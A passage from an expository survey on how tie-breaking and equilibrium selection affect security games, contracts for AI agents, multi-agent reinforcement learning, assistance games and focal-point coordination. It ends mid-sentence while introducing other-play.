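In a *security game*, a defender announces a random schedule of patrols, and an attacker then chooses a target. Researchers have used such models to schedule airport police and air marshals, and they usually assume that an indifferent attacker chooses the target the defender prefers. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018) show that this assumption can be a serious mistake in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*. They call a target *inducible* if some defender strategy makes it the attacker's only best choice.

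In one example, a single patrol can cover either targets 1, 2 and 3 together or target 4 alone. An attacker who hits target 1, 2 or 3 gets 1, 2 or 3 respectively if it is unprotected, and loses the same amount if it is protected. If the patrol covers these three targets half the time, each is worth 0 to the attacker. Target 3 is the best of the three if the patrol covers them less often than that, and target 1 is the best if it covers them more often. Target 2 is never the only best choice, so it is not inducible.

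But the defender wants the attacker to choose target 2, because the defender gains 100 by stopping an attack there and loses nothing by failing to stop one. The table gives the defender's expected payoff for several strategies, using the remaining payoffs in the example.

| Probability of covering targets 1–3 | Attacker's best target | Defender's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 3 | −0.04 |
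| 0.50 | 1, 2 or 3 | 50 if target 2, otherwise 0 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.65 | 4 | 8.55 |

In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender chooses a probability of 0.50 and has an expected payoff of 50. A small change to that probability in either direction leaves the defender with almost nothing. The best payoff the defender can secure is just under 8.8, at a probability slightly above 9/14, where the attacker switches to target 4.

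Guo and colleagues propose a solution concept that ignores targets the defender can't induce. It always exists, and in their tests it took about as long to compute as a strong equilibrium. In another of their examples, the defender's nominal payoff in the strong equilibrium is −1/3, but small adjustments to the equilibrium strategy secure only about −2/3, while a different strategy secures almost −1/2. The loss can be larger in bigger games. In one family of games with *n* targets, the recommended strategy guarantees only 1/(*n* − 1), while another guarantees 1/2.

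The problem comes from constraints on the patrols. If a patrol can skip any target on its route, the defender can reduce protection at one target without changing it elsewhere, and the usual small adjustment works as long as that target already has some protection. But air marshals on a series of connected flights, for example, can't skip one in the middle.

Guo and colleagues tested random games in ten settings, with 400 to 800 targets and 50 games per setting. Depending on the setting, the strong equilibrium's predicted payoff was higher than its strategy could guarantee in 18 to 38 per cent of games, and another strategy had a better guarantee in 4 to 14 per cent. Across all settings, the strong equilibrium's strategy still had the best guarantee in about 70 per cent of the games where the predicted payoff was too high. Even in those games, an agency that relied on the predicted payoff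 might buy too few patrols.

### Contracts that leave the agent indifferent

Contract theory uses the same structure. A *principal* offers payments that depend on results, and an *agent* then chooses an action that the principal can't observe. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) assumes that the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour and calls this the "canonical" rule.

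The tie-breaking rule matters because the cheapest contract that makes an action worthwhile usually leaves the agent indifferent. Suppose a project worth 10 to the principal succeeds with probability 0.9 if the agent works and 0.4 if not, and working costs the agent 1. If the principal pays *t* for success, the agent expects 0.9*t* − 1 from working and 0.4*t* from not working, so the agent is indifferent at *t* = 2. At that payment, the principal expects 7.2 if the agent works and 3.2 if not. Raising *t* to 2.02 makes working strictly better for the agent and costs the principal less than 0.02 on average.

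This solution works only if the principal can adjust payments finely. In an example from *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (2023), the principal can offer the agent only a quarter or a half of the reward. The agent is indifferent at a quarter, so the principal does better by offering a quarter if the agent breaks the tie in the principal's favour, and a half otherwise.

*Designing Exploration Contracts* (2024) describes breaking ties in the principal's favour as the standard assumption that makes the principal's maximization problem well defined. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) also considers breaking ties against the principal, which it calls natural, and *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) studies agents who may choose an action slightly worse than their best. *Multi-Agent Contract Design* (2023) calls the favourable assumption "unreasonable"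 for its setting with several agents, and has the principal choose the payments together with an action for each agent from that agent's best responses. This makes the assumption explicit, but the agents must still follow the principal's choice when they are indifferent.

Models without payments also use the favourable rule. In *Delegation without Priors* (2026), the principal limits which decisions the agent may take, and the agent takes the permitted decision closest to their own ideal. If two are equally close, the agent takes the lower one, which the principal prefers.

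### Accepting nothing in the ultimatum game

In the textbook solution of the ultimatum game, the proposer offers nothing and the responder accepts. The responder gets nothing either way, so this solution depends on how the responder breaks the tie. If the agents consult a reflective oracle, the oracle's output determines how the tie is broken.

Suppose the players are dividing 10 dollars and the responder rejects an offer of nothing 1 per cent of the time but accepts any positive offer. The proposer then expects 9.90 from offering nothing and 9.99 from offering one cent. If money is infinitely divisible, the proposer can always do better with a smaller positive offer, so no offer is best. As in the Stackelberg example, a solution then exists only if the indifferent follower always breaks the tie in the first mover's favor. If the smallest unit is instead a cent, a responder who always rejects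 nothing gets one cent.

The proposer therefore keeps almost everything however the responder breaks the tie, provided that small offers are possible. If the proposer can offer only nothing or half, the division does depend on that choice. The proposer offers nothing if the responder would accept it more than half the time, and otherwise offers half.

### AI agents under contract

*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) applies contracts to AI agents that act over many steps. Its theory assumes that agents break ties in the principal's favour, but the paper also tests what happens when the principal has to learn the payments. A learned payment may be slightly too low, and then an agent that would be indifferent at the exact payment strictly prefers the wrong action.

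The first test used randomly generated decision trees with 1,023 states. Ivanov and colleagues trained the principal and then paired it with an agent that always chose its exact best response. Even without extra payments to protect against errors, the principal's payoff was only about 2 per cent below the optimum, so the assumption did little harm in these simple, single-agent games.

The assumption is much stronger with several agents, because it means they will play whichever equilibrium the principal prefers. Ivanov and colleagues see no reason to expect this of agents that learn separately. They illustrate the problem with a prisoner's dilemma in which a principal pays for cooperation. The table shows what an agent gets from each action.

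| Payments | Partner defects: defect / cooperate | Partner cooperates: defect / cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 / 0 | 4 / 3 |
| 1 to each if both cooperate | 2 / 0 | 4 / 4 |
| The same, plus 2 to a lone cooperator | 2 / 2 | 4 / 4 |

The first payment makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one too. Ivanov and colleagues therefore add the second payment, so that cooperating is at least as good as defecting whatever the partner does. The principal doesn't make this payment if both agents cooperate. But each agent is now indifferent whatever the other does, so all four outcomes are equilibria, including mutual defection. The contract still relies on the agents breaking ties in favour of cooperation, unless the principal adds a small bonus for cooperating.

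A larger experiment used the Coin Game, in which two agents collect coins on a grid and do better together if each takes only coins of its own colour. The principal recommended actions and paid the agents for following them. Ivanov and colleagues then trained new agents from scratch to see whether the contracts still worked. On a 7 × 7 grid, the new agents got close to the best possible total payoff, and the payments were about 30 per cent of that total.

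On a 3 × 3 grid, the contracts failed. The new agents fell short of the best total payoff and found strategies that earned them 5 to 10 per cent more than following the recommendations. Performance recovered when the principal increased its payments by 10 per cent of the agents' total payoff. Ivanov and colleagues suspect that the original payments were too low because training had simplified the agents' possible strategies. In a complex game, the bonus needed to make an agent comply may therefore be substantial.

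*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), a later paper on paying for AI services, models an agent that chooses which language model to use and how many tokens to spend on a task. The agent switches to a more expensive model when the payment passes a threshold. In simulations based on two benchmarks, a principal and an agent that both learned by trial and error approached the predicted equilibrium. This supports the overall prediction but doesn't isolate what an agent does exactly at the threshold. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), the user can pay to inspect which model the provider used, but a provider paid exactly the extra cost of the better model would still be indifferent.

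*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) treats an agent's response as something to measure instead of assuming that the agent best-responds. It proposes that operators of personal AI agents report how strongly the agents' behaviour changes with a contract's terms. These measurements could show how far a payment must exceed the point of indifference before a particular agent reliably acts on it.

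## Solution concepts and solvers in multi-agent reinforcement learning

Agents that act over many steps, like the coin collectors in Ivanov and colleagues' experiments, may face a different game at each step. The usual model is a *Markov game*. At each step, the world is in one of several states and the players choose actions simultaneously. The state and the players' actions together determine each player's reward and the probabilities of the next state. Later rewards usually count for less, by a factor *γ* per step.

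### One equilibrium for every state

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. *Q-learning*, a standard method for a single agent, keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards. When the agent gets reward *r* and arrives in state *s′*, it moves this estimate towards

*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*),

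where the maximum is over the actions available in *s′*. The maximum serves as the value of the next state.

With several players, the *Q*-values depend on everyone's actions, and no player controls all of them. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003) point out in a survey that this makes it unclear how to update a state's value. One answer is to treat the *Q*-values in the next state, *s′*, as the payoff table of an ordinary game, called the *stage game*, and use each player's payoff at an equilibrium of that game. But if the stage game has several equilibria, there are several candidate payoffs for each player, and the update can use only one.

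In the earlier game where the first player can leave with 3/2 before the battle of the sexes, the battle is a second state. Without discounting, staying is worth 2, 1 or 2/3 to the first player, depending on which equilibrium is played there, so the first player should stay only if both will choose A. The choice of equilibrium in one state therefore changes behaviour in earlier states. If the first player's program assumes both will choose A and the second player's program assumes both will choose B, the first player stays and both get nothing.

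### Nash Q-learning and its convergence condition

Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, use a Nash equilibrium of the stage game for the update. Each agent estimates *Q*-values for all the players, so it must see the others' rewards as well as its own. The estimates provably converge if the stage games that arise during learning meet one of two conditions:

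- Every stage game has a *global optimum*, a joint action that gives every player their highest payoff in the table.
- Every stage game has a *saddle point*, an equilibrium in which no player is hurt if the others deviate.

The agents must also use the same kind of equilibrium, either a global optimum or a saddle point, in every update. The battle of the sexes has neither, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The stag hunt has both. Both hunters choosing Stag is a global optimum, and both choosing Hare is a saddle point, because a partner who switches to Stag doesn't change the payoff of a hunter who chooses Hare. The requirement to use one kind consistently is therefore a selection rule. An algorithm that always uses the global optimum learns that the game is worth 4 to each hunter, while one that always uses the saddle point learns that it is worth 3.

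*Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* gives a counterexample to a lemma in Hu and Wellman's original 1998 proof, and stronger assumptions under which the lemma holds. In practice, the conditions may matter less than the number of equilibria. Hu and Wellman tested the method on two grid games whose stage games violated the conditions. Learning always converged in the first, which had a single set of equilibrium *Q*-values, but sometimes failed to converge in the second, which had three.

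A program must also compute the equilibria, and its method may select one by accident. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, a standard method for two-player games, starts from an arbitrarily chosen action. In the stag hunt, it finds the equilibrium in which both players choose that action, whether Stag or Hare.

### Friends, foes and four objectives

*Friend-or-foe Q-learning*, which Michael Littman proposed in 2001, avoids choosing among equilibria by labelling each of the other players a friend or a foe in advance. The learner values a state at the highest payoff any joint action could give it if the other player is a friend, and at the payoff it can guarantee whatever the other player does if that player is a foe. Each rule gives a single value, so the estimates converge. But in the stag hunt, players who label each other friends choose Stag and players who label each other foes choose Hare, so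 the label determines which equilibrium is played. In the battle of the sexes, two players who label each other friends each expect a payoff of 2 and choose their own favourite, but both get 0 because their choices don't match.

*Correlated Q-Learning* (Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich, 2005) instead uses correlated equilibria, which linear programming can find. A stage game may have infinitely many of these, so each version of the algorithm adds an objective to choose among them. The table shows what four objectives select in the battle of the sexes, before and after we double the first player's payoffs. After doubling, both choosing A gives (4,1) and both choosing B gives (2,2).

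| Objective | Original game | First player's payoffs doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: largest total | any coin toss between both A and both B | both A |
| Egalitarian: largest minimum | fair coin, 3/2 each | both B |
| Republican: largest payoff to the best-off player | both A, or both B | both A |
| Libertarian: each player picks the equilibrium they like best | A against B, 0 each | A against B, 0 each |

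In the original game, the players' total payoff is 3 whenever they match, so the utilitarian objective rules out mismatches but doesn't determine who gets more. If the coin selects A with probability *λ*, the players' expected payoffs are 1 + *λ* and 2 − *λ*. The egalitarian objective maximizes the smaller of these, so its only solution is *λ* = 1/2.

Doubling one player's payoffs doesn't change either player's best responses, but it makes the utilitarian and egalitarian objectives select different equilibria. Both objectives depend on comparing the two players' units of payoff, which expected utility theory leaves arbitrary. In the stag hunt, all four objectives select Stag.

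Greenwald and colleagues prove that some versions of their algorithm converge in zero-sum and common-interest Markov games, the two classes in which players have the least to disagree about when choosing an equilibrium. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) proves convergence for the same classes under a weaker assumption, with independent agents that learn only from payoff feedback. A game can have more than one equilibrium even when players have common interests, as Colman's game of High and Low shows.

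### Populations of policies

A *policy* is a rule that chooses an agent's actions in every situation. In games too large to solve state by state, researchers often train a growing population of policies for each player. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced a general method of this kind, *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO). It repeats three steps:

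1. Play all the policies against one another and record the average payoffs. The resulting table is called the *meta-game*.
2. Give the table to a *meta-solver*, which returns a probability distribution over the policies.
3. For each player, train a new policy that is a best response to the others' distribution, and add it to the population.

The "oracle" here is just the training procedure in step 3. *Self-adaptive PSRO* (2024) lists meta-solvers that return a Nash equilibrium, a correlated equilibrium, equal weights on all policies, or a ranking called alpha-Rank.

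With a Nash meta-solver, PSRO converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. In other games, the new policies can "overfit to a specific equilibrium", according to the 2017 paper.

The starting population can determine which equilibrium PSRO reaches before the meta-solver has any effect. PSRO normally starts with a policy that acts at random. In the stag hunt, the best response to a partner who chooses Stag half the time is Hare, so PSRO adds Hare. Hare then does better than random play against either policy, and the best response to Hare is Hare, so PSRO stops without ever trying Stag. Starting with a random policy thus has the same effect as assuming, as risk dominance does, that the opponent is equally likely to choose either action.

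The choice of meta-solver matters once the population contains several equilibria. Suppose the players of the battle of the sexes have policies for A and B, and each could also learn a safe action that yields a payoff of 0.9 whatever the other player does. A player who chooses A or B against the safe action gets nothing. The table shows what the first player learns next.

| Output of the meta-solver | What the first player trains against | New policy |
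|---|---|---|
| Nash, both A | always A | none |
| Nash, both B | always B | none |
| Nash, mixed | A with probability 1/3 | safe action |
| Equal weights | A with probability 1/2 | none |
| Correlated, fair coin | A when told A, B when told B | none |

Only the mixed equilibrium leads the first player to learn the safe action, because A and B are then worth just 2/3, and the second player learns it for the same reason. Both players choosing the safe action is a new equilibrium, which is worse for both than either of the original pure equilibria. A Nash meta-solver can therefore produce different populations from the same table, depending on which equilibrium it returns.

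Alpha-Rank models players who switch one at a time to policies that give them higher rewards, and weights each joint choice by how often this process visits it. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) shows that changing the meta-solver may require changing the training step too. With ordinary best responses, PSRO can fail to reach the alpha-Rank solution of the full game. Under further conditions, it reaches that solution if new policies are trained to improve on the existing ones as often as possible instead of by as much as possible.

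*Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) extended PSRO to correlated equilibria in games with any number of players. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) used language models to search for new algorithms, including meta-solvers. The search allows one meta-solver for training and another for evaluation, where standard PSRO uses the same one for both. It measures quality by *exploitability*, which is how much players could gain by switching to a best response. This is a good measure in zero-sum games, but it is zero at every Nash equilibrium, so in the stag hunt a population that always chooses Hare would score the same as one that always chooses Stag.

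### When each agent solves the game alone

During training, one program usually computes the equilibrium for all the players. In *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games*, Krusniak, Xu and colleagues (2025) call this the "shared brain" setting and compare it with a "separate brain" setting, in which each robot computes an equilibrium on its own. Their robots plan paths while seeing only part of their surroundings. Each robot plans for itself and the others, and expects the others to follow the plans it has computed for them.

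In one simulated chase between two drones, the pursuer finds an equilibrium in which the evader turns right at the boundary, and the evader finds one in which it turns left. The pursuer then plans for a turn the evader doesn't make. Krusniak and colleagues describe the chase as effectively zero-sum. If each drone's strategy were a best response among all strategies, the mismatch would be harmless, because strategies from different equilibria of a zero-sum game also form an equilibrium together. But the drones' method considers only deterministic plans and improves them by small steps, so it may find plans that are only better than similar ones.

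To address this, each drone computes several equilibria. It keeps many guesses about where the opponent is, updates different groups of guesses using different equilibria, and gives less weight to guesses that don't fit what it sees. In tests lasting 100 steps, both drones performed better and estimated their opponent's position more accurately when they computed more equilibria. When they computed too few, the evader had the advantage.

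This helps a drone recognize which equilibrium its opponent is playing, but only after the chase has begun. The drone's own actions still follow the first equilibrium it computed, which Krusniak and colleagues call an arbitrary choice. Their main result is that planning to gather information helps. Against an evader that didn't plan this way, it cut the pursuer's average distance to the evader from 12.58 to 9.97. For these comparisons, they assumed both drones had found the same equilibrium.

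### Agents trained to different norms

Separate solutions can also conflict because their designers disagree about fairness. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) consider companies that train negotiating agents independently and deploy them without agreeing on a norm. Their simplest example has payoffs of (4,1) if both agents choose A, (2,2) if both choose B and (0,0) otherwise, which is the battle of the sexes with the first player's payoffs doubled. If a utilitarian designer trains one agent to choose A and an egalitarian designer trains the other to choose B, both agents get nothing, even if each chooses the option the other prefers.

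A third norm, which maximizes the product of the payoffs, selects a fair coin toss, with average payoffs of (3, 1.5). It does not depend on the units of payoff, but the designers would still have to agree to use it.

Stastny and colleagues tested two learning algorithms. One, a version of tit-for-tat, maximizes a chosen measure of welfare (its norm) and punishes defection. The other, LOLA, has no explicit norm and adjusts each agent's policy while anticipating how the other agent will learn. The researchers paired agents that had trained together (*self-play*) and agents that had trained separately (*cross-play*). In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, which have one obvious way to cooperate, agents typically cooperated in cross-play. In the repeated game above and a bargaining version of the Coin Game, the tit-for-tat agents did slightly worse in cross-play when they shared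 a norm and much worse when their norms differed. LOLA agents also did worse in cross-play, because different training runs had settled on different efficient outcomes.

In the bargaining Coin Game, the tit-for-tat agents made outcomes worse by mistaking some of their partner's norm-following for defection and punishing it. Stastny and colleagues therefore gave each agent a set of acceptable norms. When an agent sees its partner following a different norm, it draws another from its set instead of punishing. In the repeated matrix game, these agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no norm in common.

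However, flexibility can lower an agent's payoff. If the first player accepts either norm and the second accepts only the egalitarian one, they choose B, and the first gets 2 instead of 4. A designer who expects flexible opponents therefore has a reason to build an inflexible agent, but if both designers do this, their agents may get nothing. The experiments also assume that each agent knows the other's payoffs, which makes it much easier to tell whether the other is following a different norm or defecting.

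### Assistance games

Agents with common interests still face the problem of equilibrium selection. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models a human and a robot as players with the same reward function, which only the human knows at first. The robot learns about this function from the human's actions. Researchers now also call such models *assistance games*. The paper defines the solution as the pair of policies with the highest expected reward, so it selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium by definition. It shows that finding this pair is equivalent to a planning problem for a single agent with incomplete information.

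Suppose a human takes one fruit from a stall, and a robot then packs a box for them. The human wants a box of apples with probability 0.3 and a mixed box otherwise. The right box is worth 10 units and the wrong one 5. A human who wants a mixed box can signal this by taking a pear, which they value 1 unit less than an apple. The table shows the expected reward, which the human and the robot share.

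| | Robot treats the fruit as a signal | Robot always packs a mixed box |
|---|---|---|
| Human signals | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Human always takes an apple | 7.5 | 9.5 |

The optimal pair of strategies is for the human to signal and the robot to interpret the signal. But it is also an equilibrium for the human to always take an apple and the robot to always pack a mixed box. If the human doesn't know about the signal, a robot built for the optimal pair does worse than one that ignores the fruit (7.5 instead of 9.5). Treating the fruit as a signal is worthwhile only if the human is more than 57 per cent likely to be signalling. Even the optimal pair may not be unique, since in a game where signals don't themselves affect the payoffs, the human and robot could swap the signals' meanings.

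People may not play their part. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) observes that people may find it easier to demonstrate a task normally than to teach it optimally, which requires considering how the robot learns. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a much faster way to compute solutions, which also works when the human acts suboptimally. In their solutions to larger problems, the human teaches and the robot interprets the human's actions as teaching, which gives the human more reward. The robot still needs an accurate model of how the human departs from optimal behaviour. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) has the learning agent commit to a policy first and studies which commitment works best when the other player responds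 suboptimally.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the human and the assistant learn separately. Their total reward is compared with a fixed share, 1 − 1/*e* or about 63 per cent, of what the best pair of policies would have earned. Over *T* rounds, the shortfall grows at most roughly as *T*^(3/4). If the two first agree on a code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, they don't have to discover one while learning, and the shortfall grows at most roughly as √*T*. Ignoring constants and logarithms, these limits are 1,000 and 100 after 10,000 rounds. The guarantee assumes that the human follows the paper's learning algorithm, so it doesn't cover a human who ignores the code.

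### Entropy regularization

One can also modify the players' objectives until only one equilibrium remains. In a *logit equilibrium*, players choose better actions more often but never choose any action with certainty. A player chooses action *a* with probability proportional to exp(*Q*(*a*)/*α*), where *Q*(*a*) is the action's expected payoff against the others' strategies and *α* is the *temperature*. Players choose this way when they maximize expected payoff plus *α* times the *entropy* of their strategy, a measure of its randomness. Adding this entropy term to the objective is called *entropy regularization*.

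In the stag hunt, the probability *s* of choosing Stag must satisfy

*s* = 1 / (1 + exp((3 − 4*s*)/*α*)).

At a temperature of 0.2, this has three solutions, in which the probability of choosing Stag is about 0, 0.83 and 0.99. Above about 0.28, only one solution remains, and in it the hunters favour Hare. At 0.3, each hunter chooses Stag less than once in 10,000 times. Regularization strong enough to make the equilibrium unique therefore selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, which gives each hunter 1 less than if both chose Stag. In the battle of the sexes at a temperature of 1, each player chooses their favourite with probability 0.57 in the only solution, so they match less than half the time. If the players have equal temperatures, a unique solution must treat them alike, as in Harsanyi and Selten's theory.

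In *DICE*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to teams of language models. They argue that such teams are unstable because nothing determines which of several working conventions the models follow. They let the temperature vary between agents and situations, and prove that the equilibrium is unique if the lowest temperature exceeds *L*, a measure of how strongly each agent's incentives depend on the others' policies. Under further conditions, learning converges quickly to this equilibrium.

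Their example is a game in which two players get 1 each if both choose L, 0.7 each if both choose R, and nothing otherwise. As the temperature rises past about 0.26, the number of equilibria drops from three to one, and the remaining equilibrium favours L. But L is both payoff dominant and risk dominant here, so the example can't show the problem that arises in the stag hunt. Regularization also lowers the players' average payoff, even when it selects the better equilibrium. They choose L about 97 per cent of the time just above the threshold, but only about 85 per cent of the time at 0.425, the temperature at which a simpler theorem in the paper guarantees uniqueness. Their average payoff at that temperature is about 0.75.

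The paper's guarantee about *regret*, the total payoff lost during learning, needs a similar qualification. Xie and colleagues show that a learner without regularization can lose a fixed amount per round relative to the better of two equilibria. With regularization, the total loss stays bounded, but they measure it relative to the regularized equilibrium. Hunters who quickly settle on Hare would have bounded regret by that measure, while losing 1 per round relative to the better equilibrium.

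One version of the method leaves the language models unchanged and learns settings such as how randomly they generate text, while the other fine-tunes the models. On six reasoning and planning benchmarks, the first version scored on average 4.3 percentage points higher than comparison methods of the same type, and the second scored 8.5 points higher. Part of this gain comes from generating eight attempts and selecting the best. With one attempt each, the first version averaged 79.8 per cent, against 78.5 per cent for three agents with fixed settings. This 1.3-point difference is a better estimate of what learned coordination adds on these benchmarks.

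The effect was larger in a text version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards. Removing the regularization lowered the score from 18.7 to 14.3, and quadrupling the temperatures lowered it to 15.4. Hanabi was the only benchmark on which Xie and colleagues could check the uniqueness condition, because estimating *L* for whole language models takes too much computation. They report that the lowest temperature exceeded *L* by 0.074, which is hard to reconcile with their stated default of 0.01 unless *L* was negative.

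A unique equilibrium could in principle solve the "separate brain" problem if all designers used the same temperatures. In the cooking game Overcooked, the first version scored about the same with new partners (110.6) as with its own (110.4). But teams of the same size that coordinated by debate, without regularization, did better with new partners (108.5) than with their own (101.3), so this test offers little evidence that regularization explains how well the first version did with new partners. On planning tasks with many constraints, Xie and colleagues found that when their agents failed, they had typically agreed on an inferior convention.

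## Focal points and shared labels

Agents that have never trained together can still reach the same equilibrium if one option stands out to all of them. A *focal point* is an option that players expect each other to choose because it stands out, rather than because its payoffs are better. The economist Thomas Schelling developed this idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York City without communicating beforehand. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Meeting at any other time and place would also be an equilibrium, but people already thought of the station as a meeting place.

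### What the payoffs leave out

In another of Schelling's questions, two people each name heads or tails and win a prize if they match. In one role 16 out of 22 people chose heads, and in the other 15 out of 22 did, so a random pair with one person from each role would have matched 58 per cent of the time. In a different question, two people each claim part of 100 dollars, and both get nothing if their claims add up to more than 100. Any two claims that add up to exactly 100 are an equilibrium, but 36 out of 40 people claimed exactly 50.

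The payoffs can't explain why people choose heads, since swapping the names "heads" and "tails" leaves the game unchanged. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that if two players only need to match on one of *n* options, the only strategies that ignore all labels are for both to choose each option with equal probability. They then match with probability 1/*n*, which is also the most that either player can guarantee. In a theory that ignores labels, such as Harsanyi and Selten's, trying to name the same side of a coin is equivalent to trying to name different sides. People do better than chance when they try to name the same side, but two strangers who know each other only as "me" and "the other" have no obvious way to do so when they try to name different sides.

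People might match because they think alike, or because they reason about each other. To separate these explanations, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, asked one group to pick any answer they liked and another to try to give the same answer as a partner. The researchers then compared how often two random members of the same group matched. If people coordinated only by saying what first came to mind (*primary salience*), matches would be equally common in both groups. They were more common in the second group, whose members may have considered what would come to their partner's mind (*secondary salience*) or looked for a rule that singles out one answer (*Schelling salience*).

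Ballestero and colleagues repeated this design with 301 people in the United States, who answered twelve questions such as "name a city" or "name a colour". Two people gave the same answer 14 per cent of the time when picking freely and 31 per cent of the time when trying to match by reasoning about each other's choice.

### When the players want different things

Schelling thought that focal points would also work in games like the battle of the sexes if the players cared much more about matching than about which option they matched on. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich tested this with several games in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008). In one, subjects imagined that they and a University of Chicago student were each choosing which of two skyscrapers to go to. Subjects often coordinated on the option with the more salient label when the payoffs were equal, but much less often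 when each player slightly preferred a different option. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues note in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (2019) that in the most extreme cases, a payoff difference of 2 per cent made people coordinate less often than if they had chosen at random.

Crawford and colleagues explain this with a *level-k* model, in which players reason a limited number of steps ahead. In a simple version, a level-1 player expects the partner to choose the partner's own favourite, and so gives way. A level-2 player expects the partner to give way, and so insists. Two players match only if they are at different levels, because otherwise both give way or both insist. If a share *x* of the population is at level 1 and the rest are at level 2, a random pair matches with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*), which is never above 1/2 and is 42 per cent if *x* is 0.7. In this account,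 players use labels only to break ties between equal payoffs, so even a tiny conflict of interest makes the labels irrelevant.

Isoni and colleagues consider that conclusion too extreme. They cite two games from Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, in which players had to match on one of three options without salient labels:

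| Payoffs from matching on each option | Players who chose the third option |
|---|---|
| (10,9), (9,10), (9,8) | 5.6% |
| (10,9), (9,10), (9,9) | 69% |

The third option is the odd one out in both games. Level-k reasoning predicts that almost nobody will choose it, which is true only in the first game. Faillo and colleagues find that people are more willing to coordinate on such an option if it divides the payoffs more equally than the others do.

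The kind of label matters too. Isoni and colleagues had two players claim discs on a table, with one disc closer to each player. In similar earlier experiments, people coordinated more often when they could use the rule "take the closer disc", even when their interests conflicted, although the conflict made coordination harder. Isoni and colleagues expected the rule to work better if players couldn't see the conflict. But when players knew only their own payoffs, they coordinated no better than in the ordinary battle of the sexes, and possibly worse. When neither player knew the exact payoffs, the rule helped more, but less than in games without a conflict.

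### What theories of focal points add

A theory needs more than the payoffs to predict a focal point. Michael Bacharach's theory adds *frames*, the sets of features that players use to describe their options. Suppose two people win a prize if they choose the same ball from a box of two red and eight blue balls, and one of the blue balls has a faint scratch. Everybody notices the colours, but a person who notices the scratch thinks the other will notice it with probability *v*. People who see only the colours do best to choose a red ball, because only two balls are red. Those who notice the scratch match half the time if they also choose red, and with probability *v* if they choose the scratched ball.

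Both conventions are equilibria if *v* is above 1/3. A person who notices the scratch and expects others who notice it to choose the scratched ball gets *v* from choosing it too and (1 − *v*)/2 from choosing red. Bacharach selects the convention that is better for the players, so the scratch is the focal point only if *v* is above 1/2. The theory therefore needs a list of features, the probability that players notice each one, and payoff dominance. Payoff dominance is easier to apply here than in the original game, where matching on any ball is equally good.

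Robert Sugden's labelling theory lets players describe the same options differently. A random process gives each player private labels, which may be correlated with the other player's, and a strategy is a rule for choosing among labels. Suppose two players have to name the same flower, and a rose comes to mind first for 50 per cent of people, a tulip for 30 per cent and a lily for 20 per cent. If both follow the rule "say what comes to mind first", they match with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. If both follow the rule "say what comes to mind first for most people", and both know the frequencies, they always match. Sugden assumes that players follow the rule that would be best if both followed it. This assumption again selects the better equilibrium, but among rules, and it requires the players to know how labels arise.

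Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller (1990) study players who share no labels but play repeatedly and see each other's choices, so their shared history creates the focal point. With two identical levers, the players can only choose at random until they match, and can then repeat the successful choice. On average, they miss once before they match. With three levers, they may do better. If they miss in the first round, there is exactly one lever that neither has pulled, and both can pull it in the second round. The average number of misses therefore falls to 2/3, even though a first-round miss is more likely than with two levers.

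### The lever game and other-play

Separately trained agents face the same problem, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) call *zero-shot coordination* in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Designers train their agents independently, and the agents must then cooperate the first time they interact. The designers are allowed to agree on a learning method but not on what the agents will do.

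In one example, two agents each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained together by self-play learn to match on one of the nine, but a second training run may settle on a different lever. If each run is equally likely to end at any of the nine, agents from separate runs match with probability 1/9, for an average reward of about 0.11. They would get 0.9 if both pulled the tenth lever, but agents trained by self-play never learn to pull it because its reward is lower.

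Other-play finds this solution by training an agent with a partner that uses the same policy under different labels. A *symmetry* is a relabelling of the states, actions and observations that leaves the rules and rewards of the game unchanged. In the lever game, any rearrangement of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, but the tenth always stays in place. If *J* is the expected reward of a pair of policies, other-play looks for the policy *π* that maximizes the average of

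*J*(*π*₁, *φ*(*π*₂))

over all symmetries *φ*, where *π*₁ and *π*₂ are the policy's instructions for the two players. If each player pulls the tenth lever with probability *m* and otherwise one of the nine, this average is

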